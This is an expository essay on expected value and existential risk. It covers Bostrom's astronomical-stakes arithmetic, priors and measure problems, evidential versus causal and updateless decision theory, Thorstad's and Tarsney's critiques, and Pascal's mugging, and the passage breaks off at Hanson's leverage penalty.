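# Logical uncertainty, the measure problem and cosmic stakes in decision theory

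## Probability, measure and expected value: the background

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of another permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. People who want to prioritize such risks over ordinary problems usually argue from expected value, which is the sum of the values of an option's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Bostrom gives a much-quoted calculation in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). Earth may remain habitable for another billion years, and perhaps a billion people could live on it sustainably at any one time. If each of them lives for about a century, there is room for 10¹⁶ future lives. A project that lowers the probability of an existential catastrophe by one millionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, is then worth as much in expectation as saving 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives, or a hundred million. Bostrom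 presents this estimate as cautious because it leaves out space settlement and minds that run on computers.

Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, explains why the definition covers more than extinction. A permanent global totalitarian regime, or a war after which advanced civilisation never re-emerged, would leave people alive but still destroy most of what the future could have held. Extinction itself can count as a catastrophe only if it is premature, because humanity will die out some day whatever anyone does, if only through the heat death of the universe.

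The figure of a hundred million comes from three inputs: weights for the ways the world might go, values for the outcomes, and a rule for choosing based on those weights and values.

The weights are credences, or degrees of confidence. There is no record of past human extinctions from which to calculate a frequency, so Bostrom takes a probability to be roughly the confidence that an ideally reasonable observer would have on present evidence. The result depends on other credences besides the 10⁻⁸, because counting all 10¹⁶ lives as at stake assumes that humanity will probably last if it survives the present danger. Suppose instead that every century carries the same risk r, and that the centuries humanity survives are worth v, 2v, 3v and so on. Surviving this century is then worth v/r² in expectation, counting the century itself, and cutting its risk by a fraction f is worth fr × v/r², or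 fv/r. That formula appears on the blog of the Oxford Uehiro Centre, in an argument that pessimists about risk should be less enthusiastic about reducing it. If r is 20 per cent, even eliminating this century's risk is worth only 5v. Thorstad, in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, begins with Bostrom's calculation and argues that such estimates have been inflated.

In assigning values, Bostrom explicitly assumes that lives usually have positive value, that two similar lives have twice the value of one, and that it makes no difference when a life takes place or whether the person already exists. Greaves points out that some moral views do not fit these assumptions. For example, someone who gives strong priority to reducing suffering over increasing happiness has less reason to think premature extinction bad.

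The rule is to choose the option with the highest expected value. Bostrom condenses it into a rule of thumb he calls maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. He contrasts this with maximin, which is to choose the action with the least bad worst case. Bostrom thinks that following maximin would amount to "partying as if there were no tomorrow", because some chance of extinction remains whatever we do, and a follower of maximin would plan as if extinction were certain.

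### Probability spaces, priors and updating

The standard way to make the weights precise is a probability space, written as a triple (Ω, F, P) in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability*. Ω is the set of all possibilities under consideration, exactly one of which is actual. F is a collection of subsets of Ω, which are the propositions that have probabilities. It contains Ω, and whenever it contains A and B it also contains "not A" and "A or B". P gives each proposition in F a non-negative number. Ω gets 1, and if A and B cannot both be true, "A or B" gets the sum of the numbers for A and B.

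An engineer looks after an old dam. Based on similar dams, she thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that this one has a crack. Her sensor goes off for 80 per cent of cracked dams and 20 per cent of intact ones. Ω has four members. The middle column of the table shows her prior, the probabilities she assigns before taking the evidence into account.

| Possibility | Prior | After the alarm |
|---|---|---|
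| Cracked, alarm | 0.08 | 0.31 |
| Cracked, silence | 0.02 | 0 |
| Intact, alarm | 0.18 | 0.69 |
| Intact, silence | 0.72 | 0 |

Then the alarm goes off. The engineer updates in two steps, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* calls zeroing and rescaling. First she sets the probability of every possibility in which the sensor stayed silent to zero. Then she divides the probabilities of the two that remain by their total, 0.26, so that they sum to 1. "Intact, alarm" remains 2.25 times as likely as "cracked, alarm", because the alarm goes off in both and so gives her no reason to change the ratio.

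Suppose a repair costs 20 million dollars, and a cracked dam will burst and cost 100 million if left alone. Before the alarm, doing nothing had an expected cost of 0.10 × 100 = 10 million, half the price of the repair. After the alarm, doing nothing has an expected cost of 0.31 × 100 = 31 million, which is more than the price of the repair, so she should repair the dam.

This procedure doesn't specify where her 10 per cent should come from. Philosophers call this the problem of the priors, and it can be severe. On some consistent priors, a hundred black ravens in a row make it less likely that the next raven will be black. Subjective Bayesians accept any consistent prior, while objective Bayesians require more than consistency. Many of them appeal to a principle of indifference, under which one should spread credence evenly over the possibilities unless there is a reason not to. An engineer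 with records of other dams can mostly ignore the dispute, but it is harder to ignore when the possibilities are whole universes and no such records exist.

### Infinite collections and the description-length prior

The principle of indifference gives each face of a die a probability of one sixth. The same approach fails for the whole numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, because their probabilities must add up to 1. Equal positive probabilities, however small, add up to infinity, and zeros add up to zero. This argument relies on countable additivity, the axiom that extends the addition rule from two possibilities to an endless list of them. Vanchurin (2014), in *The Continuum of Discrete Trajectories in Eternal Inflation*, blames this axiom for the trouble cosmologists have with probabilities in an infinite universe.

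One might hope to fall back on proportions. Surely half of the whole numbers are even? Guth and Vanchurin (2011), in *Eternal Inflation, Global Time Cutoff Measures, and a Probability Paradox*, show what is wrong with this. List the numbers in their usual order, count the even ones among the first N, divide by N, and let N grow: the share settles at 1/2. Now list two odd numbers for every even one:

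1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4, 9, 11, 6, …

Every whole number still occurs exactly once. The number 2 is third, 4 is sixth and 6 is ninth, so no even number is left out. Yet the share of even numbers now settles at 1/3, only because the order of counting has changed. Counting the same collection with nine odd numbers for every even one would make the share settle at 1/10.

Guth and Vanchurin stress that a simple rule (start at one, and every number has a successor) still fixes exactly which numbers are in the collection. To say how common the even ones are, one has to add something to the rule, such as an order in which to count. A measure is an addition of this kind. It assigns weights to universes, regions or observers, from which one can compute probabilities. The usual order is an obvious candidate for whole numbers, but cosmologists have no equally obvious order for the regions of an endlessly growing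 universe.

Another option is to give up equal weights. The infinite series 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on adds up to 1, so an infinite list of hypotheses can have a valid prior if the weights shrink fast enough. A description-length prior halves a hypothesis's weight for each extra bit in the shortest computer program that produces it. A hypothesis with a 10-bit program gets 2⁻¹⁰, about one in a thousand, and one with a 30-bit program gets about one in a billion. The total stays at or below 1 as long as no program is the beginning of another. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, uses weights of this form. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) uses AIXI as its example of an agent that stands outside its environment. AIXI considers every computable environment but is itself uncomputable, so no machine could run it.

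Such a prior penalises worlds for being complicated but not for being big. A few lines of code can print a trillion zeros, whereas a program that prints the record of a thousand coin tosses usually has to be about as long as the record itself.

### Empirical, logical and self-locating uncertainty

Suppose a coin has landed under someone's hand. Whether it shows heads is an empirical question. Worlds with heads and worlds with tails are both consistent, and the person doesn't know which kind they are in until they lift their hand. The probability space above fits this case exactly.

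Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from things one already knows. For example, nobody has computed the 10¹⁰⁰th decimal digit of pi, and a confidence of one tenth that it is a 7 seems sensible. But the digit follows from the definition of pi, so it is the same in every consistent world. The statement "it is a 7" therefore holds either throughout Ω or nowhere in it, and its probability must be 1 or 0. Standard probability theory excludes logical uncertainty by assuming that the reasoner is certain of every mathematical truth, an assumption known as logical omniscience. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate it with Alexei, a video-game player who can hold an entire game in his mind. He may be unsure which game he is playing, but he always knows what a given game will do when he presses a given button. People and computers lack this ability because they are smaller than the world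 they reason about.

The remaining kind of uncertainty is about one's own position. Suppose a hospital patient wakes once on Monday and once on Tuesday, and a drug erases her memory of the first waking. She knows all of this in advance. When she wakes, she may know every fact about the week and still not know what day it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) gives a purer case, due to David Lewis. Two gods know every fact about their world, including that one of them lives on the tallest mountain and the other on the coldest, but neither knows which of the two he is.

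If the members of Ω are whole worlds, "today is Monday" does not correspond to any subset of Ω, since the patient's one world contains both days. The usual solution is to make each possibility a pair consisting of a world and a position in it. This requires weights over positions as well as worlds. For the patient, a weight of one half for each day seems natural, but the problem with the even numbers arises again for someone unsure which of infinitely many observers she is.

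### Evidence, causes and policies

Computing an expected value requires the probability of each outcome given each option, and decision theorists disagree about what "given" means. Evidential decision theory uses ordinary conditional probability, which is how likely the outcome is on learning that the agent performs the act. Causal decision theory counts only what the act would bring about. The two theories recommend different choices in Newcomb's problem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes. An agent can take a closed box alone or take it together with an open box that holds $1,000. The closed box holds $1,000,000 if a reliable predictor foresaw that she would take only that box, and nothing if the prediction was that she would take both. If the predictions are right 99 per cent of the time, conditional probabilities give taking one box an expected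 value of 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and taking both an expected value of $11,000. But her choice cannot change a prediction that has already been made, so whatever probability she gives to the million being there, taking both boxes yields $1,000 more. Evidential theorists observe that people who take one box end up richer, and causal theorists answer that the problem is set up to reward irrationality.

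Decision theorists also disagree about whether an agent should choose acts or policies. She can wait for the evidence, update, and pick the best act, or she can start by picking a policy, a plan that assigns an act to every observation she might make, and then carry it out. In the dam example, both methods lead the engineer to repair only if the alarm goes off. By the prior, that policy has an expected cost of 7.2 million, against 10 million for never repairing and 20 million for always repairing. Soares and Fallenstein's *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2014) describes a case where the two methods give different results. A blackmailer can predict how a stock-trading program will behave. He can release a virus that will cost the program $150 million unless it pays him $100 million, and he will release it only if he is confident of being paid. Once the virus is out, paying is cheaper, so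 a program that chooses acts by their causal consequences pays, and the blackmailer, knowing this, releases it. If the program has a policy of refusing, he doesn't release the virus. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that agents should choose policies. This is half of Wei Dai's updateless decision theory, the view that one should follow the policy that looks best by one's prior, whatever one has since learned. The other half is to treat the choice as fixing the output of a decision procedure wherever it runs, including in a predictor's model of the agent.

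Causal theorists can accept much of this. One reply, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that it may be rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box in Newcomb's problem even though the act itself is irrational. The same could hold for refusing blackmail. The remaining dispute is whether a plan's merits also make it rational to carry the plan out when the time comes. This dispute is clearer when the blackmailer is fallible. If he mistakenly releases the virus against a refuser less than two-thirds of the time, refusal still has the lower expected cost under the prior, because 150 × 2/3 = 100. But when he does make the mistake, the refusing program loses $150 million when it could have paid $100 million, and it has this information when it refuses.

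## The astronomical waste argument

Bostrom's estimate of a hundred million lives leaves out space colonization, which he had considered ten years earlier in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). There he points out that stars are already burning with nobody to use their energy, and estimates how many worthwhile lives humanity forgoes by delaying colonization.

### From stars to lives per second

The calculation covers the Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxies to which the Milky Way belongs. This is only a small part of what humanity might reach, but the larger the region, the harder it is to be sure that no other civilisation will get there first. The steps are:

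1. The supercluster contains about 10¹³ stars.
2. With advanced nanotechnology, a civilisation could surround a star with a planet-sized computing structure and get about 10⁴² operations per second out of it. All the stars together would give 10⁵⁵.
3. A human brain performs about 10¹⁷ operations per second or fewer, and simulating its surroundings adds little. The supercluster could therefore run 10⁵⁵ / 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸ human minds at once.
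4. If a life lasts about a century, each century of delay costs 10³⁸ lives. A century has roughly 3 × 10⁹ seconds, which makes about 10²⁹ lives per second in Bostrom's rounding.

Bostrom also gives an estimate for readers who doubt that a person could exist in a computer. If an average star could support 10¹⁰ biological humans, the supercluster could hold 10²³, and each second of delay would still lose more than 10¹³ (ten trillion) lives. His estimate that includes simulated people is 10³⁸, which is 10¹⁵ times larger. Bostrom accepts the difference because his argument only requires the number to be huge.

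To turn lives into value, he makes much the same assumptions as in his 2013 estimate, though he thinks weaker ones would be enough. Someone who also values diversity, which might grow more slowly than population, reaches a similar conclusion as long as a significant part of what they value adds up across people.

Bringing settlement forward by one second would create more lives than any ordinary charity could hope to save, but Bostrom argues that reducing existential risk matters more. A delay loses only the lives that would have fitted into it, whereas an existential catastrophe loses all of them. Galaxies last for billions of years. Suppose the stars stay usable for one billion years and support the same population throughout. A delay of one year then loses a billionth of the total, while one percentage point of existential risk reduces the expected total by a hundredth, as much as a delay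 of ten million years. Bostrom's own figure is "over 10 million years". Nobody today could plausibly delay settlement by more than decades, so he concludes that utilitarians should try to minimise existential risk and worry about speed only afterwards.

The number of lives per star cancels out of this comparison, so safety would beat speed by the same margin if each star supported ten people. The margin depends only on how long the future lasts. As the EA Forum's *Astronomical waste* entry notes, people often use the phrase for what extinction would destroy, although Bostrom's paper uses it for the loss from delay. "Astronomical stakes" is a better name for the loss from extinction.

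The ranking of safety over speed also depends on caring about people who might never exist. On a person-affecting view, our obligations are mainly to people who exist now or will come to exist, and extinction is bad only for its victims. Bostrom estimates that it would take an average of 40 years from each of the six billion people then alive. That loss is on the scale of world poverty or disease, which makes existential risk one very important problem among several. But some people alive today might live long enough to benefit from space settlement, for example through a breakthrough in life extension, and Bostrom thinks it would be overconfident to put the chance below 1 per cent. If so, present people also have an enormous stake in the cosmic future, but they need it to arrive before they die, so someone with a person-affecting view has to trade safety against speed.

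### Strong longtermism

Bostrom's conclusion for utilitarians is conditional on our actions having even the slightest effect on the probability of settlement. *The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) instead makes a claim about the choices people actually face. It is now a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism*, edited by Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025).

Thornley's *Summary* of the argument describes two theses, one about the value of our actions and one about what we should do. In the 2021 text, the thesis about value (axiological strong longtermism) makes two claims about the most important decisions facing agents today. The first is that every option that is near-best overall is also near-best for the far future, and the second is that every such option delivers much larger benefits in the far future than in the near future. This thesis is much stronger than the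 description of longtermism accompanying the 2025 volume, which calls improving the long-term future "a key moral priority of our time". That description leaves room for other key priorities, while strong longtermism makes the far future decisive wherever it applies.

Strong longtermism needs several premises that Bostrom could leave out. Besides the future being large, someone today must have an option that improves it in expectation, and by more than the best use of the same money on present problems. Our ignorance of remote side effects must not swamp that improvement, which is why Greaves and MacAskill devote a section to "cluelessness". The thesis about what we should do needs a further moral premise, roughly that when so much is at stake, one ought to choose one of the best options, even if morality would normally permit other choices.

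None of this requires every decision to depend on the far future. According to Greaves and Tarsney (2023), in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, the standard case for longtermism concerns a small set of risks and a small set of choice situations. Those situations probably include deciding how to give away a million dollars but not choosing a birthday present.

### Changing the trajectory

Nick Beckstead proposed an adjustment to Bostrom's argument in 2013. Bostrom compares reaching the stars sooner with reaching them at all, but people can also affect how well a surviving civilisation fares. Beckstead thinks the general trajectory along which our descendants develop matters most, and extinction is only one way it can go wrong.

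Some bad trajectories, such as permanent global totalitarianism, already count as existential catastrophes, so the adjustment matters for smaller changes. If humanity is likely to survive, making the whole surviving future 1 per cent better is worth about as much as removing one percentage point of extinction risk. A modest but lasting improvement in institutions or moral values could therefore compete in value with work to prevent extinction.

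That condition is demanding. Tarsney's *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* lists four things that determine the value of trying to make a persistent difference. The better state has to be significantly better, people have to be able to make it more likely, it has to last once it exists, and the worse state would have had to last too. Extinction meets the last condition unusually well, because an extinct species doesn't recover. A good constitution can fail either of the last two conditions, because a later government may repeal it, or the country might have adopted something similar within fifty years anyway. Beckstead's adjustment therefore adds projects with possible cosmic value, but for most of them persistence is harder to establish than for survival.

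### Thorstad's objection

In *High risk, low reward*, David Thorstad challenges the argument while accepting expected value, total welfare and equal concern for future people. He asks what follows if existential risk is as high as many people who want to reduce it believe. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the risk by 2100 at one in six, and participants at a 2008 conference in Oxford gave a median estimate of 19 per cent for human extinction by the same date. Thorstad uses a figure of 20 per cent per century.

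In the simplest version of his model, every century of human existence has the same value v, every century carries the same risk r, and a catastrophe ends everything. Humanity gets through the present century with probability 1 − r, through this one and the next with probability (1 − r)², and so on. The expected value of the future is

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

At r = 20 per cent this comes to 0.8v/0.2 = 4v, or four centuries' worth. At 0.1 per cent it is 999v.

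Now let someone cut this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, without affecting any later century. The chance of getting through this century rises by fr. Getting through it is worth v for the century itself plus v(1 − r)/r for what comes after, which adds up to v/r. The gain is therefore

fr × v/r = fv.

The gain does not depend on r. With r at 20 per cent, removing this century's risk altogether (f = 1) raises the value of the future from 4v to 5v, a gain of v. Removing a risk of 2 per cent would also gain v. A greater danger gives us more risk to remove, but if later centuries are just as dangerous, it also shortens the future we save, and the two effects cancel exactly.

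A gain of one century is still a great deal, but no project removes all of the risk. A project that reduces the risk by a trillionth gains a trillionth of a century, and Thorstad suggests that lifting several people out of poverty may be worth more than that.

The contrast with Bostrom is just as sharp when the reduction in risk is measured in percentage points. If the risk is 20 per cent per century, reducing this century's risk by one percentage point is worth 0.01 × v/0.2 = 0.05v, or five years of human existence. Bostrom's figure is more than ten million years. The difference comes from assumptions about later risk. A billion years is ten million centuries, and a civilisation's expected lifetime is that long only if its risk per century is about one in ten million. Bostrom doesn't discount the future for being distant, but a constant risk has the same effect as a discount rate, simply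 because survival is uncertain.

Thorstad also considers several ways in which value might grow from century to century. If the value of a century rises with the square of its number, a 10 per cent cut in this century's risk gains 4.5v when r is 20 per cent and 49,950v when r is 0.2 per cent. If it rises with the cube, as it might for a civilisation spreading through space in all directions at once, the same cut gains 60.5v at 20 per cent and about 75 million v at 0.2 per cent. Growth makes mitigation more valuable at every level of risk, but it also widens the gap between the gains at low and high risk. Even the 60.5v gain is large for removing a tenth of this century's risk, but it depends on cubic growth starting at once, and Thorstad points out that demographers expect the population to shrink.

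He also considers actions that lower the risk in every century, such as founding lasting institutions. When r is 20 per cent, cutting the risk in every century by 10 per cent gains only five-ninths of v, because the remaining risk of 18 per cent per century still makes an early catastrophe likely. Cutting it by 90 per cent gains 45v.

### The time of perils

The most promising reply is that risk won't stay constant. Carl Sagan suggested that technological civilisations pass through a "time of perils", when they can destroy themselves but haven't yet learned to avoid it. If humanity gets through, it may be fairly safe for a very long time.

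Suppose the risk is 20 per cent this century and 0.1 per cent per century afterwards. Surviving this century is then worth v for the century itself and 999v for the later ones, or 1,000v in total. Removing this century's risk raises the chance of getting that value by 20 percentage points, a gain of 0.2 × 1,000v = 200v. Under constant risk the same action gained v, so assuming that later centuries are safer makes it 200 times as valuable.

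The reply depends on the dangerous period being short. The table gives Thorstad's results for an action that cuts this century's risk by a tenth, assuming a risk of 20 per cent in each dangerous century.

| Later risk per century | 2 dangerous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3.0v |

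He compares two people who each have a 20 per cent chance of dying every day. One faces this risk for a weekend and can then expect a long and happy life, so she should spend heavily on staying alive. The other faces it for a year and will almost certainly die whatever he does, so he would do better to enjoy the time he has.

One possible reason to expect the risk to fall two-hundredfold within a century or two is that humanity will grow wiser, as Sagan and Ord hope. Thorstad thinks they give too few details. Greater unity, for example, would lead governments to count the interests of all humanity, not only those of their own citizens. But several countries already contain at least 5 per cent of the world's population, so unity would multiply the number of people their governments have reason to protect by at most twenty.

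In Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic model, extra consumption matters less to people as they get richer and survival matters more, so a society that allocates its resources optimally moves labour and research into safety fast enough to drive risk towards zero. Thorstad regards this as one of the best arguments available. His main objection is that danger in the model comes from consumption, while the people who worry most about extinction blame new technology, such as engineered pathogens. Safety research can also create risks. For example, a device for deflecting asteroids away from Earth could deflect them towards it. And actual societies may spend much less than the optimum on safety, because every country would like the others to pay.

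Settling other planets would protect humanity against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord estimates the total risk from natural causes at only one in ten thousand over the next century. A few colonies in the solar system would also offer little protection against a pathogen that travels with people. Thorstad sets aside whether artificial intelligence could end the dangerous period by putting a single body in charge of managing such risks, because that raises too many separate questions. A more general worry is that we should assign a very low prior to living in the few centuries that determine humanity's future.

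These are good reasons for doubting the time of perils, but an expected-value argument can work even if the hypothesis is improbable. Suppose a century is worth v. With 10 per cent credence in the one-century version above and 90 per cent in constant risk, removing this century's risk gains 0.1 × 200v + 0.9 × v, or about 21v. The gain would be much larger if the later risk were lower. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a critique of Thorstad on the EA Forum, quotes Beckstead's related view that it is overconfident to give either a very high or a very low probability to humanity surviving for a full billion years. Even a 1 per cent chance of surviving that long gives the future an expected value of at least 100,000v.

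Thorstad's result is therefore best read as showing that someone who is confident that risk is high and will stay high can't also claim that reducing it now has astronomical value. They could make that claim if they were unsure whether risk will stay high, but nearly all of the value would then come from the possibilities in which humanity becomes very safe.

### Dividing a budget among risks

In Thorstad's model, protecting humanity in one century is worth less when other centuries are dangerous. Similarly, reducing one danger is worth less when there are others in the same century, since humanity has to survive all of them. Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, worked out how to divide a budget among such dangers and tested whether people divide it that way.

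They suppose the risks are independent. Each has a current probability of survival, s, and an addressability, a, which is how much that probability rises for each unit of money. The aim is to maximise the product of the survival probabilities. The optimal rule is to fund the risk with the lowest ratio s/a until its ratio matches the next lowest, then fund both together, and continue in this way until the money runs out.

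For example, suppose we have a 50 per cent chance of surviving one danger and an 80 per cent chance of surviving another, and the whole budget would add ten percentage points to either. Spending everything on the worse danger gives an overall survival chance of 0.6 × 0.8 = 48 per cent. An even split gives 0.55 × 0.85 = 46.75 per cent, and spending everything on the other danger gives 0.5 × 0.9 = 45 per cent. The worse danger is the better target because the two chances are multiplied, and adding ten points to the lower one raises the product by a larger proportion. Elga and colleagues give a more surprising case, in which raising one survival probability from 4 to 9 per cent beats raising another from 40 to 80 per cent.

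In their first experiment, 783 people in the United States passed an attention check and completed the task. Each played the director of an organisation with a hypothetical $100 million to divide among three risks, and each received six problems from a set of 120. Participants spread the money too evenly. On a measure of evenness where an equal three-way split scores 1.10, their allocations averaged 1.03 and the optimal allocations averaged 0.83. Participants also gave too little to the dangers humanity was least likely to survive.

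Part of the evenness may come from averaging. If half the participants put everything on one risk and half on another, the average looks like a compromise that nobody chose. But averaging can't easily explain the neglect of low survival chances. Elga and colleagues fitted a simple rule with one weight for survival probability and another for addressability. The weights that reproduced the optimal allocations were 3.63 and 2.98, while those that reproduced the participants' allocations were 0.97 and 2.39. Participants therefore responded to addressability about four-fifths as strongly as they should have, and to survival probability only about a quarter as strongly.

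A second experiment tested whether clearer instructions would help. One group of 797 people saw how much each investment would raise the chance of avoiding a disaster. Another group of 492 also saw the factor by which spending the full budget would multiply that chance. This factor contains the ratio the optimal rule requires. Neither presentation improved the allocations, and 59 per cent of those who started the version with the factors failed the attention check.

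The participants were members of the public, and policymakers might do better. The problems also assumed that every dollar achieves as much as the last, which is rarely true. Participants weren't asked how much survival is worth, so the results give no direct support to Bostrom or to Thorstad. But they are a reason to distrust quick intuitions about which risk should get the money. Elga and colleagues suggest showing decision makers complete budgets, each labelled with its effect on total risk, so that they don't have to compare individual projects.

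### Tarsney's epistemic challenge

Participants in the experiment knew exactly what their money would achieve, whereas real donors are uncertain, and more so the further ahead they look. Tarsney cites research in which the accuracy of expert political forecasts declines towards chance within about five years, and he notes that tiny differences in complex systems can have large effects later. Even if the future is enormous, our predictable influence on it may fade so quickly that what we should do still depends on near-term effects.

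Tarsney tests this by comparing two ways of spending $1 million. Public health programmes in poor countries would save about 333 lives with the money, at a cost of $3,000 each. He counts 30 years of healthy life for each person saved, for a total of 10,000 quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). Using the money to reduce existential risk would instead slightly raise the probability that an intelligent civilisation exists a thousand years from now.

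In the notes to *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*, Tarsney estimates how much a million dollars could raise the probability of human survival. Humanity will perform about 10¹⁶ hours of work over the next thousand years, and a million dollars buys 20,000 hours, or two trillionths of the total. If all that work together could raise the probability by one percentage point, the million dollars would raise it by 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. This estimate is deliberately low. Other figures he discusses imply gains from 6.4 × 10⁻¹⁴ to 10⁻⁷ or more.

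Tarsney models the fading of influence with what he calls exogenous nullifying events. A later catastrophe might destroy the civilisation that the donor helped to save. Or, if humanity had died out, another intelligent species might have evolved or arrived and taken its place. After either event, it no longer matters whether humanity survived the first thousand years. He gives such events a constant annual probability r, which works like a discount rate on the donor's achievement.

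He then builds two models of what the donor might have saved. In the steady state model, humanity stays on Earth and stops growing. If there are ten billion people, each living one QALY per year, a 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ chance of preserving them is worth 0.0002 QALYs for every year the effect lasts. The effect would have to last 50 million years to match the public health programme.

In the cubic growth model, humanity settles space at a tenth of the speed of light, and both the settled volume and its value grow with the cube of time. The existential risk grant now beats public health if r is below about 0.000135 per year, or just over 1.3 per cent per century. A constant risk of 20 per cent per century is about sixteen times this limit. The risk of 0.1 per cent in the time of perils example is well below it.

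The result is extremely sensitive to r. With cubic growth, the expected value from settlement is proportional to the integral of t³e⁻ʳᵗ over time, which equals 6/r⁴. Halving r therefore multiplies the value by sixteen, at least while settlement remains inside the galaxy. The donor's initial effect matters much less. Making the grant ten thousand times as effective would raise the highest tolerable r only about tenfold.

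This sensitivity favours the far future for someone unsure about r. A donor might give just 1 per cent credence to a scenario in which r is a tenth of the threshold and space settlement happens, and treat the grant as worthless otherwise. The grant is worth about 10,000 times as much as public health in that scenario, so its expected value is about 100 times as great. But the probability that the scenario holds and her million dollars makes the crucial difference is 1 per cent of 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, or two in ten thousand trillion.

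Tarsney calls his conclusions mixed. For someone who maximises expected value and is willing to rely on minuscule probabilities, the case for longtermism looks robust against the epistemic challenge. But on some plausible views of the world, the case holds only because of such probabilities, and accepting it means tolerating fanaticism, the view that any sure good is worse than some tiny probability of a sufficiently large good.

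## Pascal's mugging and the leverage penalty

Tarsney's tiny probabilities come from estimates that better research could correct. In Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment, a stranger simply announces an enormous outcome, and expected value still seems to favour doing what he wants. The name alludes to Blaise Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of infinite happiness in heaven makes it worth believing in God. The mugging leads to a similar conclusion with finite numbers.

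### Two versions of the mugging

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI, set out the problem in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007). A stranger demands five dollars, claiming that we all live in a computer simulation and that he has powers from outside it. He threatens to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people if he doesn't get the money.

The arrows are Donald Knuth's notation for very large numbers. One arrow means exponentiation, so 3↑3 = 27. Two arrows repeat it, so 3↑↑3 = 3²⁷, or about 7.6 trillion. With three arrows, 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents (3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3, and so on) with about 7.6 trillion threes in it. The stranger's number has four arrows. For comparison, the observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms.

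Anyone would think the stranger is almost certainly lying, but that doesn't make the expected stakes small. Yudkowsky suggests writing the probability that the stranger is telling the truth as a decimal point, a string of zeros as long as the Bible, and then a 1. Multiplying 3↑↑↑↑3 by that probability still gives, for practical purposes, 3↑↑↑↑3.

*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom 2009) replaces the threat with an offer. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal to hand over his wallet in exchange for a larger sum tomorrow. The wallet holds 10 livres, and Pascal puts the chance of getting back ten times that at perhaps 1 in 1,000. The mugger therefore raises the offer to 20,000 livres, 2,000 times what the wallet holds, but Pascal replies that he is much less likely to receive 20,000 livres than 100. So far he can refuse, because the probability he assigns falls as the promised sum grows.

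Then the mugger claims to have magical powers and offers extra days of happy life. He asks how likely it is that he has these powers and will use them to keep any promise he makes, however extravagant. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion, or 10⁻¹⁶. The wallet is worth one happy day to him, so a promise of 10¹⁶ days would be a fair trade. The mugger promises 10¹⁸. The expected gain is 10¹⁸ × 10⁻¹⁶ = 100 days, less the one day the wallet is worth, so Pascal hands over the wallet.

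Pascal's mistake, if he makes one, is to give the same probability to promises of every size, which lets the mugger name a payoff large enough to make up for the low probability. Yudkowsky later objected that Bostrom's numbers are too small to show the real difficulty, because he would put the chance that a random stranger has such powers below one in 10¹⁸. The difficulty begins with numbers so large that no ordinary way of assigning probabilities gives probabilities small enough to offset them.

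### Why a description-length prior doesn't help

A description-length prior seems strict because it halves a hypothesis's probability for each bit needed to specify it. It gives very little weight to the stranger's story, which needs a long program to specify the laws of his universe, his mind and his reasons for wanting five dollars. Suppose he promises to save a googol (10¹⁰⁰) lives. This is about 2³³², so if the program is longer than 332 bits, the expected number of lives saved is less than one. A full description of the stranger could easily be that long.

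Now he promises a googolplex, which is 10 to the power of a googol. To offset that promise, the prior would have to penalise the story by about 3.3 × 10¹⁰⁰ bits. But "10 to the power of 10 to the power of 100" is a short expression. Suppose, generously, that the story takes 1,000 bits without the number and the number adds 100. The prior probability is then 2⁻¹¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³³¹. Multiplying it by a googolplex takes 331 off an exponent of 10¹⁰⁰, which makes no noticeable difference. Changing the googolplex to 3↑↑↑3 might even shorten the program.

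The problem arises even without the stranger. Anyone using such a prior already gives some weight to hypotheses on which their smallest action affects 3↑↑4 people, and a little less to hypotheses on which it affects 3↑↑5. The second group will dominate the first in expected value, and hypotheses with larger numbers will dominate both. A policy of refusing threats can deter a blackmailer, but it doesn't help with a hypothesis that someone thinks of alone.

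People who discussed Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging* often replied that the possibilities cancel out, because the stranger might be just as likely to kill everyone if he does get the money. One commenter compared the threat to the idea that typing QWERTYUIOP might destroy a universe, which seems no more likely than that it might save one. Yudkowsky answered that the possibilities would have to balance exactly. A threat is at least slight evidence about what the stranger will do, and with 3↑↑↑↑3 lives at stake, even the slightest imbalance would determine the decision.

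One could also change the prior to penalise hypotheses that need a lot of computing time or memory. Yudkowsky regards this as a hack. The penalty would make the stranger's story very improbable, but it would also favour the view that the galaxies are tiny lights on a painted backdrop, since a backdrop takes less memory than real galaxies.

### Hanson's repair

The economist Robin Hanson suggested a better reason to doubt the stranger. It is suspicious that one particular person's five dollars would decide what happens to so many others.

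Say that someone has sole power over a group if that person's choice alone settles the group's fate. Two people can't both have sole power over the same person, so if k people each had sole power over N others, the world would need at least kN people. In a world of only about N people, k can therefore be at most one. Someone in that world who doesn't yet know which person they are should give at most a 1/N chance to being the one with that power.

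Let c be the credence that a world like the stranger's exists at all. The expected number of lives saved by paying is then

c × 1/N × N = c.

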